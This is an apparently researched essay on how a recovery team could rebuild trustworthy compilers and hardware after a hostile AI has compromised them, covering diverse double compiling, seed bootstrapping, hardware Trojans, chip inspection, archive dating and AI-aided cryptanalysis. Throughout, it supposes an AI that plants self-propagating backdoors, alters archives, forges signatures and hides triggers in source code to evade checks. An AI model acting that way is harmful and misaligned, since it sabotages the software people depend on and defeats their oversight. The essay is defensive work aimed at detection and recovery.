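One person could feasibly read the early part. At the rate of 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for the Claude compiler, the Mes interpreter would take 25 hours and Pnut's script about 31. The later part has too much code for one person to read in a reasonable time. Live-bootstrap's guide lists more than 150 steps before GCC 13.1, including three earlier versions of GCC, seven versions of Perl, eight of Python and a Linux kernel. GCC and Linux each have millions of lines, and every million would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work.

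live-bootstrap builds so many versions of Perl and Python because it rejects generated files, even if they are text. Perl's source code includes files that Perl produced, so the developers start with the oldest version of Perl 5, rewrite its remaining scripts in another language and build newer versions from there. This takes a lot of effort, but reviewers tend to skip generated files, which are often long and hard to read. The attacker behind the xz backdoor likewise relied on build files that appeared only in the release archives.

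The developers also found blocks of machine code in the source code of four Linux 4.14 drivers. Live-bootstrap removes these blocks before compiling the kernel.

A recovery team can trust some of this source more than the rest. GCC 4.7.4 dates from 2014, so a hostile AI of the 2020s cannot have contributed to it, although the AI could have altered archived copies. The team can rule out such alterations without reading the code if it finds identical copies of the release on disks that people stored separately before the AI existed. The patches, Mes, Pnut and the stage0 tools need closer attention because people have changed them recently, but they are also the shortest parts of the source.

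### Comparing a seed-built compiler with an archived one

A team that has built GCC from a seed can use it as the trusted compiler in a DDC test of an archived compiler. The team can learn more this way than by simply switching to the new GCC and discarding the archived compilers.

The team should not expect the seed-built GCC to match the archived one before this test. Live-bootstrap's GCC uses a C library called musl, whereas most Linux distributions use the GNU C library. To get a match, the team has to build the C library that the original builders used and apply the same settings.

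If the files match, an attack could have escaped detection only if it was present in both routes. The seed is too small to contain one, so on the seed's side it would have to come from the source code, the kernel, the hardware or the computer that prepared the disk. The match is also a reason to trust the seed-built compiler, because a fault or an intruder at any of the 150 steps would be unlikely to produce exactly the compiler that people had archived years earlier.

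Existing comparisons of this kind include the DDC trial on Mes and one that Huberdeau reported in January 2026, in which Pnut reproduced live-bootstrap's tcc executable. Live-bootstrap's route goes through hex0 and Mes and the other goes through a shell and Pnut, so a backdoor in any one of those four programs should have made the executables differ.

In the discussion about shpack in Guix's logs, alganet suggested a similar check on the kernel. One person would run the complete bootstrap without an existing kernel and publish hashes of the results. Others could run it from an ordinary Linux system, which is faster and works on more machines, and compare their hashes. A match would show that their kernel had not altered those files. If people did the full run before an emergency and kept the hashes on paper, a recovery team could use them without a network.

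Guix, live-bootstrap, shpack and Pnut all use tcc to get from a primitive compiler to GCC, so malicious code in tcc's source could reach every result, and the files would still match. Zarraga, who finds tcc's code hard to understand and its maintainers hard to work with, is trying to make MesCC good enough to compile GCC 4 directly. Another developer estimated that compiling GCC 4.6 this way would take weeks. A build that slow would still be useful for checking tcc, since it would have to finish only once.

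## The machine underneath the compiler

A compiler built from a readable seed still needs a processor to run it and, usually, an operating system to open and save its files. An attacker who controls either can change what a clean compiler produces.

Such an attacker can get a corrupted compiler A through DDC in several ways. The corrupted layer can add A's backdoor to the output while the tester builds stage1 or stage2, replace the finished stage2 with a copy of A, or make the comparison report a match whatever the files contain. Falsifying the comparison takes the least knowledge, since the attacker needs to know nothing about either compiler. It is also the easiest to prevent, because the team can compare both files on several unrelated machines, after changing one byte in a test copy to check that each machine reports the difference.

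### From the linker down to the chip

| Layer | What a corrupted version could do during the test | Can DDC cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linker | add code to stage1 or stage2 while joining the pieces | yes |
| Loader | start an altered copy of the compiler or the comparison program | yes |
| Operating system | give the compiler different source code, or swap a finished file | yes, but people then have millions of lines to read |
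| Firmware (built-in programs that start the machine and run its drives and network cards) | load an altered operating system, or return false data from a drive | in principle, but manufacturers seldom publish the source |
| Microcode (the processor's internal instructions) | carry out some machine instructions wrongly in chosen circumstances | in principle, with the same difficulty |
| Chip | the same, or give an ordinary program full control | only if people can compare chips |

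To cover the software layers, Wheeler expands A from the compiler to all the programs to be checked, which can include everything the machine runs from the moment it starts, and s_A to the source code of all of them. The tester takes both from a read-only disc or an inactive drive and runs DDC on a separate trusted system. The suspect system must not copy the files itself, because it could alter the copies. In 2009 Wheeler listed recompiling an entire operating system this way as future work.

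He also suggests storing as much software as possible as source code and compiling it when the machine starts, as tcc can do with the Linux kernel. DDC then has to cover only the small part still stored as executables.

Readers discussed several of these layers in LWN's *Comments on "Bootstrappable builds"* (2021). One pointed out that the GCC build can include the assembler and linker, so the new compiler rebuilds them too. A backdoor could still enter through system libraries, because pieces of them end up inside the compiler. Another reader wanted the process to begin with a compiler that writes executables directly, or to build a linker without an existing one. The hex0 route meets this condition.

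Firmware is harder to replace. A reader named GNUtoo suggested encrypting everything on a drive, so that the drive's firmware handles only encrypted data and can hardly make a targeted change. The machine would then start from a separate memory chip. Several computers would check that chip by reading and rewriting it in random order. A corrupted computer would risk exposure each time it altered the contents, because another computer might check the chip afterwards.

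The reader who had described rebuilding the assembler and linker thought bootstrapping projects had become less important, because he believed the real threat was now in the microcode. He gave no example of such an attack. But Wheeler notes that microcode begins as software. Only someone with its source code could apply DDC to it.

### Two ways to disguise a file

A compromised operating system can run a backdoored compiler but return a clean file whenever someone copies or examines the compiler. The tester then gets a match for a file the system doesn't run. Reading the drive from a different machine bypasses that operating system but not the drive's firmware, which could also return the clean file.

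Alternatively, the system can store a clean compiler and alter or replace it at run time. Reading the drive from a different machine will not reveal this, because the stored file is clean. The tester has to extend the test to the components that could make the change, such as the loader and the kernel. Each added component leaves the attacker fewer places to hide the code that makes the change, and Wheeler points out that the attacker often cannot know which components the tester will include.

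Both deceptions work only while people keep using the corrupted system. If a recovery team copies the compiler to an uncompromised machine, it gets the clean file and leaves the attack behind. The greater risk to the team therefore comes from the machines where it runs the test and uses the result.

Ordinary Linux systems do similar things for harmless reasons. When Wheeler wrote, many distributions used prelink, which rewrites installed programs to make them start faster, and testers had to capture the files before prelink ran. Many also used ccache, which saves time by returning an earlier result if the source and compiler appear unchanged. If ccache returned one compiler's output in place of another's during DDC, the test would be invalid, so Wheeler advises switching it off.

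### Why chips are hard to compare

Any computer can check whether two files contain the same bytes. No equivalent test exists for chips, because even good chips made from one design have small defects that differ from chip to chip. A strict comparison would reject good chips, and one that allowed for these defects might accept an altered chip. The result would also apply only to the chip tested, whereas anyone can use a hash to confirm that their file matches the one tested.

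The tester also has to know what the chip should look like. Many chips contain ready-made blocks from other companies, whose contracts may bar the chip's designers from seeing the details. Factories also adjust layouts in ways they do not disclose. Wheeler says many designers do not realise that factories may intentionally make chips that differ from their designs.

People design chips with software that runs on existing chips, so a corrupted chip could in theory corrupt its successors, as a corrupted compiler can. Wheeler thinks DDC could detect this if someone found a reliable way to compare chips. He considers the attack much less likely than its software counterpart, partly because there are easier ways to attack hardware.

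### Altering a chip during manufacture

Most companies that design chips send the layout to an outside factory. Researchers have shown that a malicious change to a chip, called a hardware Trojan, can be extremely small.

In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed only the dopants, the impurities that give different parts of a transistor their electrical properties. An inverter normally outputs the opposite of its input, but using the wrong type of dopant in parts of it made it always output 1. The wiring and the visible shapes of the transistors stayed the same.

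The 2013 talk *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Each 128-bit number should be unpredictable, but in the altered design it depends on only as many random bits as the attacker chooses. The slides report that with 32 bits, the output still passed a standard set of randomness tests. An attacker would then need to try at most about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

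The altered generator also passes its built-in self-test, which runs part of the circuit on a fixed input and compares a short checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can choose alterations that change this output but not its checksum. Becker and colleagues thought an attacker's main difficulties in practice would be understanding the design and finding out how the manufacturer tested it.

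A dopant change can hardly contain an elaborate trigger, which makes it easier to find by testing. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) overcomes this by adding a tiny circuit with a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge whenever a particular wire in the processor switches, and slowly leaks it away. In normal use the wire switches too rarely to fill it. A trigger program makes the wire switch rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then changes the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the machine. One such trigger program alternates two kinds of division.

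Yang and colleagues had the OR1200, a small open-source processor, manufactured with this circuit inside. The added circuitry took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100°C, and a variety of ordinary test programs did not set it off. In *DELTA*, Gupta, Desai and colleagues later described a trigger that depends less on rapid switching and evades a detector of such attacks.

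In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues showed in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an attacker may be able to compromise a chip without adding anything to it. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation, and some cells with opposite functions look the same under an electron microscope. In layouts of Ibex, another open-source processor, swapping three cells in one version and two in another gave every program full privileges, though the team did not manufacture these chips. The change has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as a program accessed something that should have been off limits.

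An AI might be able to make such a swap without controlling a factory. Dorschel and colleagues consider a remote attacker who alters the design file on its way to the factory or while it is stored there. Normal production would then put the change into every chip.

### What inspection can find

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well people can find altered cells in four chips with smallest features ranging from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, one researcher changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. The others then had to find where the chips and the design files differed.

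They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms. They caught all 16 cells that seemed to have been added and 21 of the 24 replacements. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. A single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

Imaging an area of about one or two square millimetres took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. At the rate achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, a processor of 100 square millimetres would take about five months of continuous imaging. Preparing a chip for imaging destroys it, so the team can never use a chip it has checked. Examining a few samples works well if the attacker altered the design file, because every chip then has the change. If only 1 per cent of the chips in a large shipment were altered, a random sample of 20 would miss them all 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

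Dorschel and colleagues improved the software and found all 40 changes in the same images. But their method could not distinguish the cells in five pairs from the 28-nanometre library, although the cells in each pair did different things. Better microscopes might separate some of them. It would be cheaper for designers to avoid those cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would make chips only slightly larger or slower. Neither measure would stop a factory that was free to make any change, and the researchers see no practical defence against that.

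Dopant changes are even harder to see. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the cost of imaging a chip's contact layer at 16 times that of a wiring layer. It concludes that finding dopant changes is possible in theory but extremely difficult in large modern designs.

X-rays can image a chip without destroying it. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors, but says that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection. The methods also require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso) reports that collecting the data for one image took 40 hours, which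 could in theory fall to one hour.

The experiment imaged a tiny sample at about 14,000 resolution elements a second, a rate that covers roughly 130 cubic micrometres in 40 hours. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre of chip to a depth of 5 micrometres would take about 177 years. It would still take more than four years if each 130-cubic-micrometre volume took only an hour. A recovery team could examine a few suspicious spots this way, but not a whole processor.

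### Older and unrelated machines

The team cannot inspect its processors thoroughly, but it can choose ones that the AI is unlikely to have altered. A chip made before the AI existed cannot contain the AI's changes, although somebody may have updated the machine's firmware since. An ordinary PC from the 2000s is old enough and still useful. For instance, a developer ran part of live-bootstrap on a Core 2, a type of processor first sold in 2006.

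Much older machines have too little memory for GCC. One LWN reader suggested the Altair 8800, a hobbyist computer from the 1970s, but added that it might be hard to find. Another proposed building a computer from relays (electrically operated switches). He thought it would be at least as big as a refrigerator and carry out perhaps ten instructions a second. At that speed, a billion instructions would take about three years. If each byte needed 100 instructions, converting the text of hex0 would take an hour, longer than doing it by hand.

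The team can also run the same build on unrelated types of processor. GCC can run on one type and produce code for another, so an ARM machine and an x86 machine can each compile the same source into an x86 executable. If the compiler is deterministic and its output does not depend on the machine it runs on, the two executables should be identical. An altered chip in one machine would go undetected only if the other machine altered its executable in exactly the same way. The machines should also have different drives and network cards, and preferably chips from different factories.

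This also makes software attacks harder. An LWN reader called it inconceivable that a backdoor in a GCC from 1995 could survive a chain of compilers leading to a modern GCC for AMD64, a processor design published in 2000. He thought it would be hard enough for a backdoor to survive a detour through GCC for ARM or PowerPC. He was thinking of human attackers, and an AI that knew the sequence of compilers in advance might be able to write a backdoor that survives the detour.

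An emulator written for the purpose gives some of the same protection on a suspect chip. The chip carries out the emulator's instructions instead of the compiler's, so a trigger that depends on a compiler's usual sequence of instructions will probably not fire. The source text still passes through the machine's memory, but the emulator could store it in scrambled form. This protects only against triggers aimed at the compiler, not against a chip that is faulty for every program.

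### A computer on a reprogrammable chip

Another option is to choose the processor's design after the chip has left the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of simple circuits that users can connect in different ways by loading a file called a bitstream. *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (Somlo, 2019) describes a project at Carnegie Mellon University to build a complete computer this way from public source code, including the processor's design. The finished computer can run all the tools needed to rebuild itself.

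A factory that wanted to plant something like A2 would not know where the privilege bit would be, because the bitstream determines that later. The regular grid should also be easier to inspect than an ordinary processor. Somlo argues that an attack in the silicon could then at most stop the computer, not compromise it while it appears to work. That may be too optimistic, since the circuitry that loads the bitstream is in the same place on every chip and could be a target.

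The software that turns a processor design into a bitstream is a kind of compiler, and a corrupted version could put a backdoor into the processor. But a bitstream is a file, so people can compare two of them bit for bit. *Field Stripping a Weapons System* (2019), a set of slides by Somlo, describes the steps. The team first runs DDC on a C compiler on an ordinary x86 machine. It then uses that compiler to build the chip-design tools and an operating system for the new computer, and produces the bitstream. The new computer then rebuilds everything itself. The team can also compare the rebuilt files with the ones from the x86 machine, which checks the results across two unrelated processors.

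By 2023 the computer could run Fedora Linux, according to Somlo's *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*. It ran at 50 MHz with 512 MB of memory, far slower than a modern phone. A larger FPGA would allow a faster machine, but the one Somlo had in mind required proprietary design software. He excluded the physical chip from the project's scope.

*Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* shows the computer building a bitstream for its own circuit board in a recording 4 hours and 45 minutes long. The bitstream was for a small test circuit, not the whole computer. Somlo started from a ready-made Fedora image, so the demonstration shows that the tools run on the machine, but not that they are free of backdoors. His published command for building the full design picks a random starting number each time, which a team using DDC would have to set to a constant value and record.

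### What a hardware trigger would have to recognise

To defeat DDC from inside a processor, a trigger would have to detect that the machine was compiling a particular compiler, and a payload would then have to turn the output into exactly the file under test. The instructions and numbers a processor handles depend on which compiler built the checker, which operating system is running and where everything is in memory. If the team writes a new checker or uses an unusual system, the attacker could not have known these details when the chip was made. The trigger would then have to detect compilation in general, and the payload would have to find the right place in unfamiliar output.

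Yang and colleagues needed 91 cells for a digital version of A2, which did little more than count how often a wire switched. A circuit that recognised an unknown compiler would probably be thousands of times larger, and Puschner and colleagues detected added cells more reliably than other changes. Hiding the attack in microcode or firmware would avoid the extra cells, but the attacker would still have to write a program that could recognise unfamiliar software.

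The difficulty favours the defender, but an attacker may be able to avoid it. A2 does not have to recognise a compiler, because any program that performs the right divisions can take control of the machine, and software can then carry out the rest of the attack. An AI could hide those divisions in the source code of a program the team intends to build, where reviewers might take them for ordinary arithmetic. Isolating the machine would not help if that source was already in the archive.

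The altered random-number generator does not need a trigger. It would leave every compilation unchanged, so DDC would give a correct match on a machine that contained it. If the team then used that machine to create the secret keys protecting its new network, the AI could guess them.

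## Whether archived compilers are enough

Wheeler's test checks an existing compiler, but a recovery team only needs to end up with one clean compiler. As Skrimstad did with Go, the team can therefore build a new compiler from source through several old ones, which also avoids the problem of missing build records. The team doesn't have to find out whether any particular old compiler is clean, and can discard them all afterwards.

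### Comparing archived compilers with one another

Let s be the source code of the compiler the team wants, and let T1 to Tk be archived compilers that can compile it. For each one, on a separate machine, the team compiles s and then uses the resulting compiler to compile s again:

Ri = c(s, c(s, Ti)) for i = 1 to k

This is DDC for a self-parented compiler, repeated with k different trusted compilers. There is no compiler under test, so the team compares the results R1 to Rk with one another. The source s must include the assembler, linker and libraries as well as the compiler, so that the routes share no old tool.

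Call a route clean if Ti translates s accurately and the machine carries out both compilations faithfully. Assume also that s describes a sound compiler, meaning one that translates s accurately when somebody has built it correctly. Then if all the results are identical and at least one route is clean, every result corresponds to s:

1. Let route i be a clean one. Ti translates s accurately, so c(s, Ti) does too, and Ri corresponds to s, as in the proof of the first DDC theorem.
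2. Every other result is the same file as Ri, so it corresponds to s too.

If at least one route is clean and all the results match, then no corruption from the archived compilers survived in the results. Nobody has to know which route was clean, and some of the archived compilers may still be corrupted.

The proof holds even if s is not deterministic, but the test is then of little use because clean routes could produce different files. If s is deterministic, all clean routes give the same result, since their intermediate compilers all behave as s specifies. Two different results therefore mean that at least one route is not clean. Wheeler notes that a compiler may still run tasks in parallel, in an unpredictable order, as long as its output never changes.

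Each site should also write its result to a write-once disc and note the file's hash on paper before it hears any other site's, so that no site can change its result to match the others. Every site then compares all the discs. The team should install the compiler from one of those discs, not from a copy left on a build machine, which could have changed since the comparison.

People must have reviewed s as well, since this test, like DDC, cannot find malicious code in the source.

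Building a modern GCC requires a C++ compiler, so the team should run the comparison on a small compiler written in plain C, such as tcc. Many more of the archived compilers could probably handle it with minor changes. Once the results match, the team can use that compiler to build larger ones in sequence. Those later builds need clean machines and reviewed source, but they don't each need several old compilers that can handle them.

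### Three compilers and three possible outcomes

With three archived compilers, the results can all agree, one can differ from the other two, or all three can differ.

| Outcome | What it shows, if s is deterministic and the settings match | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| R1 = R2 = R3 | all the results are clean, or no route was | one attack common to all three routes |
| R1 = R2, but R3 differs | at least one route is not clean | either result could be the clean one, or neither |
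| all three differ | at least two routes are not clean | one result may be clean, or none |

If all three agree, the remaining doubt is whether one attacker could have corrupted every route in the same way. That depends on the compilers' origins, and adding more from the same family hardly reduces the doubt, as in the example with ten related compilers. The team should next try a fourth route that starts from an unrelated compiler or a readable seed, on a different type of machine. If that result matches too, the team can start using the compiler and give the hash to other sites so they can repeat the test.

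If one result differs, it is tempting to trust the other two. But a clean route 3 would also produce this pattern if T1 and T2 shared an attack. Say that T1 and T2 come from one Linux distribution and have a 20 per cent chance of carrying the same attack, while T3 comes from an old commercial disc and has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a different one. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance that the majority result is the corrupted one is 83 per cent:

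0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When each compiler gets one vote, an attacker who corrupts a common ancestor of several compilers gets all of their votes.

The team should rule out innocent causes, then swap the machines and repeat both routes. If the odd result stays with the machine, the machine is at fault. If it moves with T3, the compilers differ, but this doesn't show which is at fault. Compiling s once more with R3 can help. If the output is R1, the cause was probably an ordinary defect in T3 that disappeared after another round, since a self-copying backdoor would still be there.

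The bytes that differ provide the best evidence, as in the trial with the two Lisp compilers. A fourth compiler also helps, provided the team judges it by its ancestry. If T4 shares no ancestry with T3 and also leads to R3, an attacker would have had to put the same attack in both to corrupt R3.

When all three results differ, at most one route can be clean, since two clean routes would agree. At first, though, it is more likely that s isn't deterministic or that the settings differed. The team can run each route twice on one machine to find out. If each route keeps producing its own result and the team finds no innocent cause, it should not use any of the three. It could try again with a smaller compiler, whose differences people can read, or build from a seed.

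A single clean route prevents a false agreement, so an attacker who has reached only part of the archive cannot make this test approve a corrupted compiler. The attacker can still delay the team, because one corrupted compiler is enough to cause a disagreement.

### How old a copy really is

The proof holds only if at least one route is clean, and the reason to believe this has to come from the archive's history. The simplest reason is that a copy was out of the AI's reach before the AI could have altered it.

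An archived compiler should be dated by when someone could last have changed the copy. If somebody copied a 1995 compiler from a server to a disc in 2026, it counts as a 2026 compiler, because the AI could have altered it on the server the day before.

Investigators may not know exactly when the compromise began. If they can only place it between 2025 and 2027, a copy sealed in 2024 is safe from this AI, but one sealed in 2026 may not be. An archive that seals a new deposit every year lets the team go back as far as it needs to and lose at most about a year of usable software. If the archive instead updates a single deposit in place, the team has no earlier copy to go back to, and every update is another chance to corrupt the deposit.

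A sealed copy may still contain a backdoor that a human attacker inserted before it was sealed. Comparing results from several unrelated copies also checks for this.

Several organisations should hold originals, preferably in different countries. If three custodians download the same file from the same server, their copies protect against fire and against a dishonest employee at one of them. The copies are not independent evidence of the file's history, because it could have been altered before the download. Each custodian should log access on paper, because an AI that can reach an electronic log can edit it.

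The storage medium also matters. An ordinary drive cannot rewrite a pressed CD or DVD because the data is moulded into the disc at the factory. Recordable discs are less durable, and a drive may be able to damage or add to them. Hard disks and memory sticks are rewritable and have their own firmware. The write-protect tab on a tape cartridge works only if the tape drive enforces it. Even with a pressed disc, a corrupted drive could return false data, so the team should read the disc in drives from different makers. It should also open one custodian's set at a time and leave the others sealed until it knows its reading machines work properly.

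### Hashes, signatures and proof of age

Few copies will have been kept sealed since they were made, so a team may want to use cryptography to show that a more recent copy is identical to an old one. Hashes and digital signatures provide different kinds of proof, although both seem suited to this task.

Anyone can compute a file's hash. If the hash matches one printed in a newspaper from 2019, the file almost certainly existed in 2019, even if this copy arrived yesterday. The hash only connects the file to the newspaper, and the newspaper is evidence of the file's age because thousands of people and many libraries kept copies. The timestamping company Surety began publishing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995.

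To make a digital signature, someone combines the file's hash with a secret key, and others check the result with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the file. It doesn't prove when they signed it, because the signer supplies the date. Anyone who gets the key later can sign a new file and date it 1998. An AI could steal the key from a developer's computer or, if the signature scheme is weak enough, calculate it from the public key.

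The second possibility became much more realistic in 2026. RSA, a widely used signature method, is secure only if it is hard to find the two primes whose product is part of the public key. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published on 19 September, gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Someone else had factored an 862-bit number, RSA-260, about two weeks earlier. *New RSA number factored* compares a key that size to a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher in strength.

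Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, stresses that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of conventional computers by such methods. The work needed to factor a number N with the best known general method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, but a 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much. That work would take some 900 GPU-years, or about five weeks on ten thousand GPUs. Many signatures on software from the 1990s and early 2000s used keys of 1,024 bits or fewer, so the signatures are weakest on the compilers whose age would make them most valuable. Cosmic (2026) reports that a researcher has already factored the RSA keys of a certificate authority from the 1990s. Such authorities vouch for other people's keys, so a forger with an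 authority's secret keys could invent a signer as well as forge a signature.

New signature schemes can also lose strength quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and with little human help, Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, according to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no existing signature was affected.

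The most recent findings are an exception. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods and did not name the affected systems. They consider the findings no immediate threat to the public and say the US government's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

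Experts disagree about which systems are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Ed25519, which OpenBSD and NixOS use to sign software, relies on such a curve. He thinks RSA might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already excluded those curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes officials who see no "immediate and widespread threat".

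Even if this question is unsettled, a recovery team should assume that the AI can forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, whatever date they carry, because it may be at least as capable as the models that found the weaknesses. An old signature can still be trusted if someone printed a hash of the signed file while the key was secure, but the team is then relying on the printed hash.

Hashes have held up better. The same Anthropic post reports improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on SHA-1, an old hash function already being phased out. In 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could use this method to give an archive a harmless file and later swap in a malicious one with the same hash, but only if the attacker made both files. To replace a compiler that honest developers released in 1999, the attacker would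 have to match an existing hash, which takes about 2^160 attempts by trial and error, so a tenfold improvement would make no practical difference.

SHA-256, the usual choice today, is stronger still. A technology officer at the security company Tenable, quoted in the Chinese news report *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026), saw no public evidence that AI can speed up a brute-force search for a matching file. He estimated that even a quantum computer trying a trillion possibilities a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe. Both claims cover only brute force, and a clever enough AI might find a faster method. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes an AI workflow that found two readable messages with the same hash in one published signature design. That hash was part of a research proposal and had received far less study than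 SHA-256.

An archive can guard against a shortcut by printing each file's length and its hashes from two unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and BLAKE2. A replacement would then have to match both hashes. For signatures, the CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, similarly recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Advances in mathematics could still weaken all the evidence here except physical originals with a known history.

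### What existing archives hold

The best-known archives of software preserve source code, and a team can't run source code without a compiler.

GitHub's Arctic Code Vault is in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway. In July 2020 GitHub deposited 186 reels of film there, holding about 21 terabytes of data from a snapshot of public projects that it took on 2 February that year. Most of the data is stored as dense printed patterns like QR codes, with an index and a guide that people can read directly. The film is very strong evidence of the data's age, because an AI cannot alter it over a network.

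The snapshot contains only the current files of each project's main branch. GitHub's rules also excluded binary files larger than 100 kilobytes, although popular projects might keep theirs if there was room. The size limit excludes most compiler executables, but not a seed of a few hundred bytes, if a project had stored one with its source. The vault's copy of GCC dates from early 2020 and needs a C++ compiler to build it. It does not supply the earlier version 4.7, which can be built with a C compiler and can then compile C++. The snapshot includes build records only if developers kept them in the project. A team would also need a working computer to decode the film.

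Software Heritage, a non-profit project started by the French research institute Inria, collects source code from many hosting services with its full history. This makes it more useful than the vault for finding old releases of GCC, or malicious code that appeared in only some versions. Guix can fetch source code from it when the original site has disappeared. It has executables only if programmers put them in a repository, and it doesn't record how people built finished compilers. Its public identifiers use SHA-1, but it also computes SHA-256 hashes. It runs as an online service with mirrors, so the team would need an older offline copy or printed hashes to show that nobody had changed the archive.

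Neither archive holds an organised collection of runnable compilers with their build records. Runnable compilers survive elsewhere, mostly by accident. The Debian project's snapshot service has kept old packages since 2005, including executables of GCC and many other compilers. However, it is online, and its compilers come from one distribution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps a software library, much of it on the original discs, and publishes hashes of the files. Linux distributions and commercial compilers also used to come on pressed CDs, sometimes with books and magazines. These discs went to thousands of owners, who have had no reason to connect them to a network. A recovery team could ask strangers in several countries for the same disc and compare the copies, which would be an unusually good check on whether any had been altered or replaced since they were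 made.

| Collection | Runnable compilers | Build records | Evidence of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Code Vault | hardly any | only those kept with the source | film deposited in 2020 |
| Software Heritage | only those stored with source | only those kept with the source | hashes, if someone has an offline record of them |
| Debian's snapshot service | many, from one distribution | for some newer packages | signatures and online records |
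| Pressed discs | many, from different companies | seldom complete | the discs and their separate owners |

### What a compiler archive needs

Somebody would have to assemble a suitable archive on purpose. Most of the contents are cheap and small, and each prevents a particular failure.

| Item | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| At least three compiler executables with no recent ancestor in common | all the routes contain the same attack and agree |
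| A written ancestry for each compiler, with gaps marked | the team mistakes related compilers for independent ones |
| Each compiler's own assembler, linker, libraries and header files | the compiler cannot run, or every route borrows one suspect linker |
| Operating systems on their original discs, and unrelated machines or emulators to run them | all the routes depend on one suspect system |
| Source code for a small C toolchain that every archived compiler can build | the compilers have no common program to compare |
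| Source code for each step from that toolchain to a modern C++ compiler | the team has a clean compiler that cannot build the software it needs |
| Exact build instructions, including options, settings and directory paths | harmless differences look like attacks |
| Notes from the source review, with hashes of the files reviewed | someone changes the source after the review |
| A readable seed and the instructions for using it | every archived compiler proves unusable |
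| A short comparison program, in source form | the comparison reports a match between different files |
| Hashes from two functions, on paper, with several custodians | someone replaces a file and its electronic record |
| Sealing dates and a paper log of every opening | the team trusts a copy made after the compromise |
| Disc drives, spare parts and a printed manual | people cannot read the media, or need a computer to find out how to start one |
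| The result of a rehearsal, with its hash | the team has nothing to compare its own result with |

Rehearsing the comparison before an emergency may be the most valuable preparation. It lets people resolve the harmless differences early, seal the agreed compiler and print its hash. A later team can use that compiler if it trusts the seal, or repeat the test and see whether it gets the same hash. But a rehearsal in 2026 can't rule out tampering by an AI that had already reached all the compilers and machines involved, so it is better to use originals that have been offline for years.

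### Detection, blame and recovery

Archived compilers are enough to detect an attack if at least one route is clean, because a corrupted result will then differ from the clean one. Storing copies separately doesn't guarantee a clean route, since ten vaults that hold the same GCC executable provide only one starting compiler. The archive needs compilers of independent origin, and at least one original that the AI could not have reached.

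Archived compilers alone are not enough to find the cause when builds disagree. That also takes people who can read machine code, spare machines to swap in, and good records of where each compiler came from. In an emergency, the team may not have to find the cause. If other build routes produce matching results, and the team has independent reasons to trust those routes, it can investigate the compiler that disagrees later.

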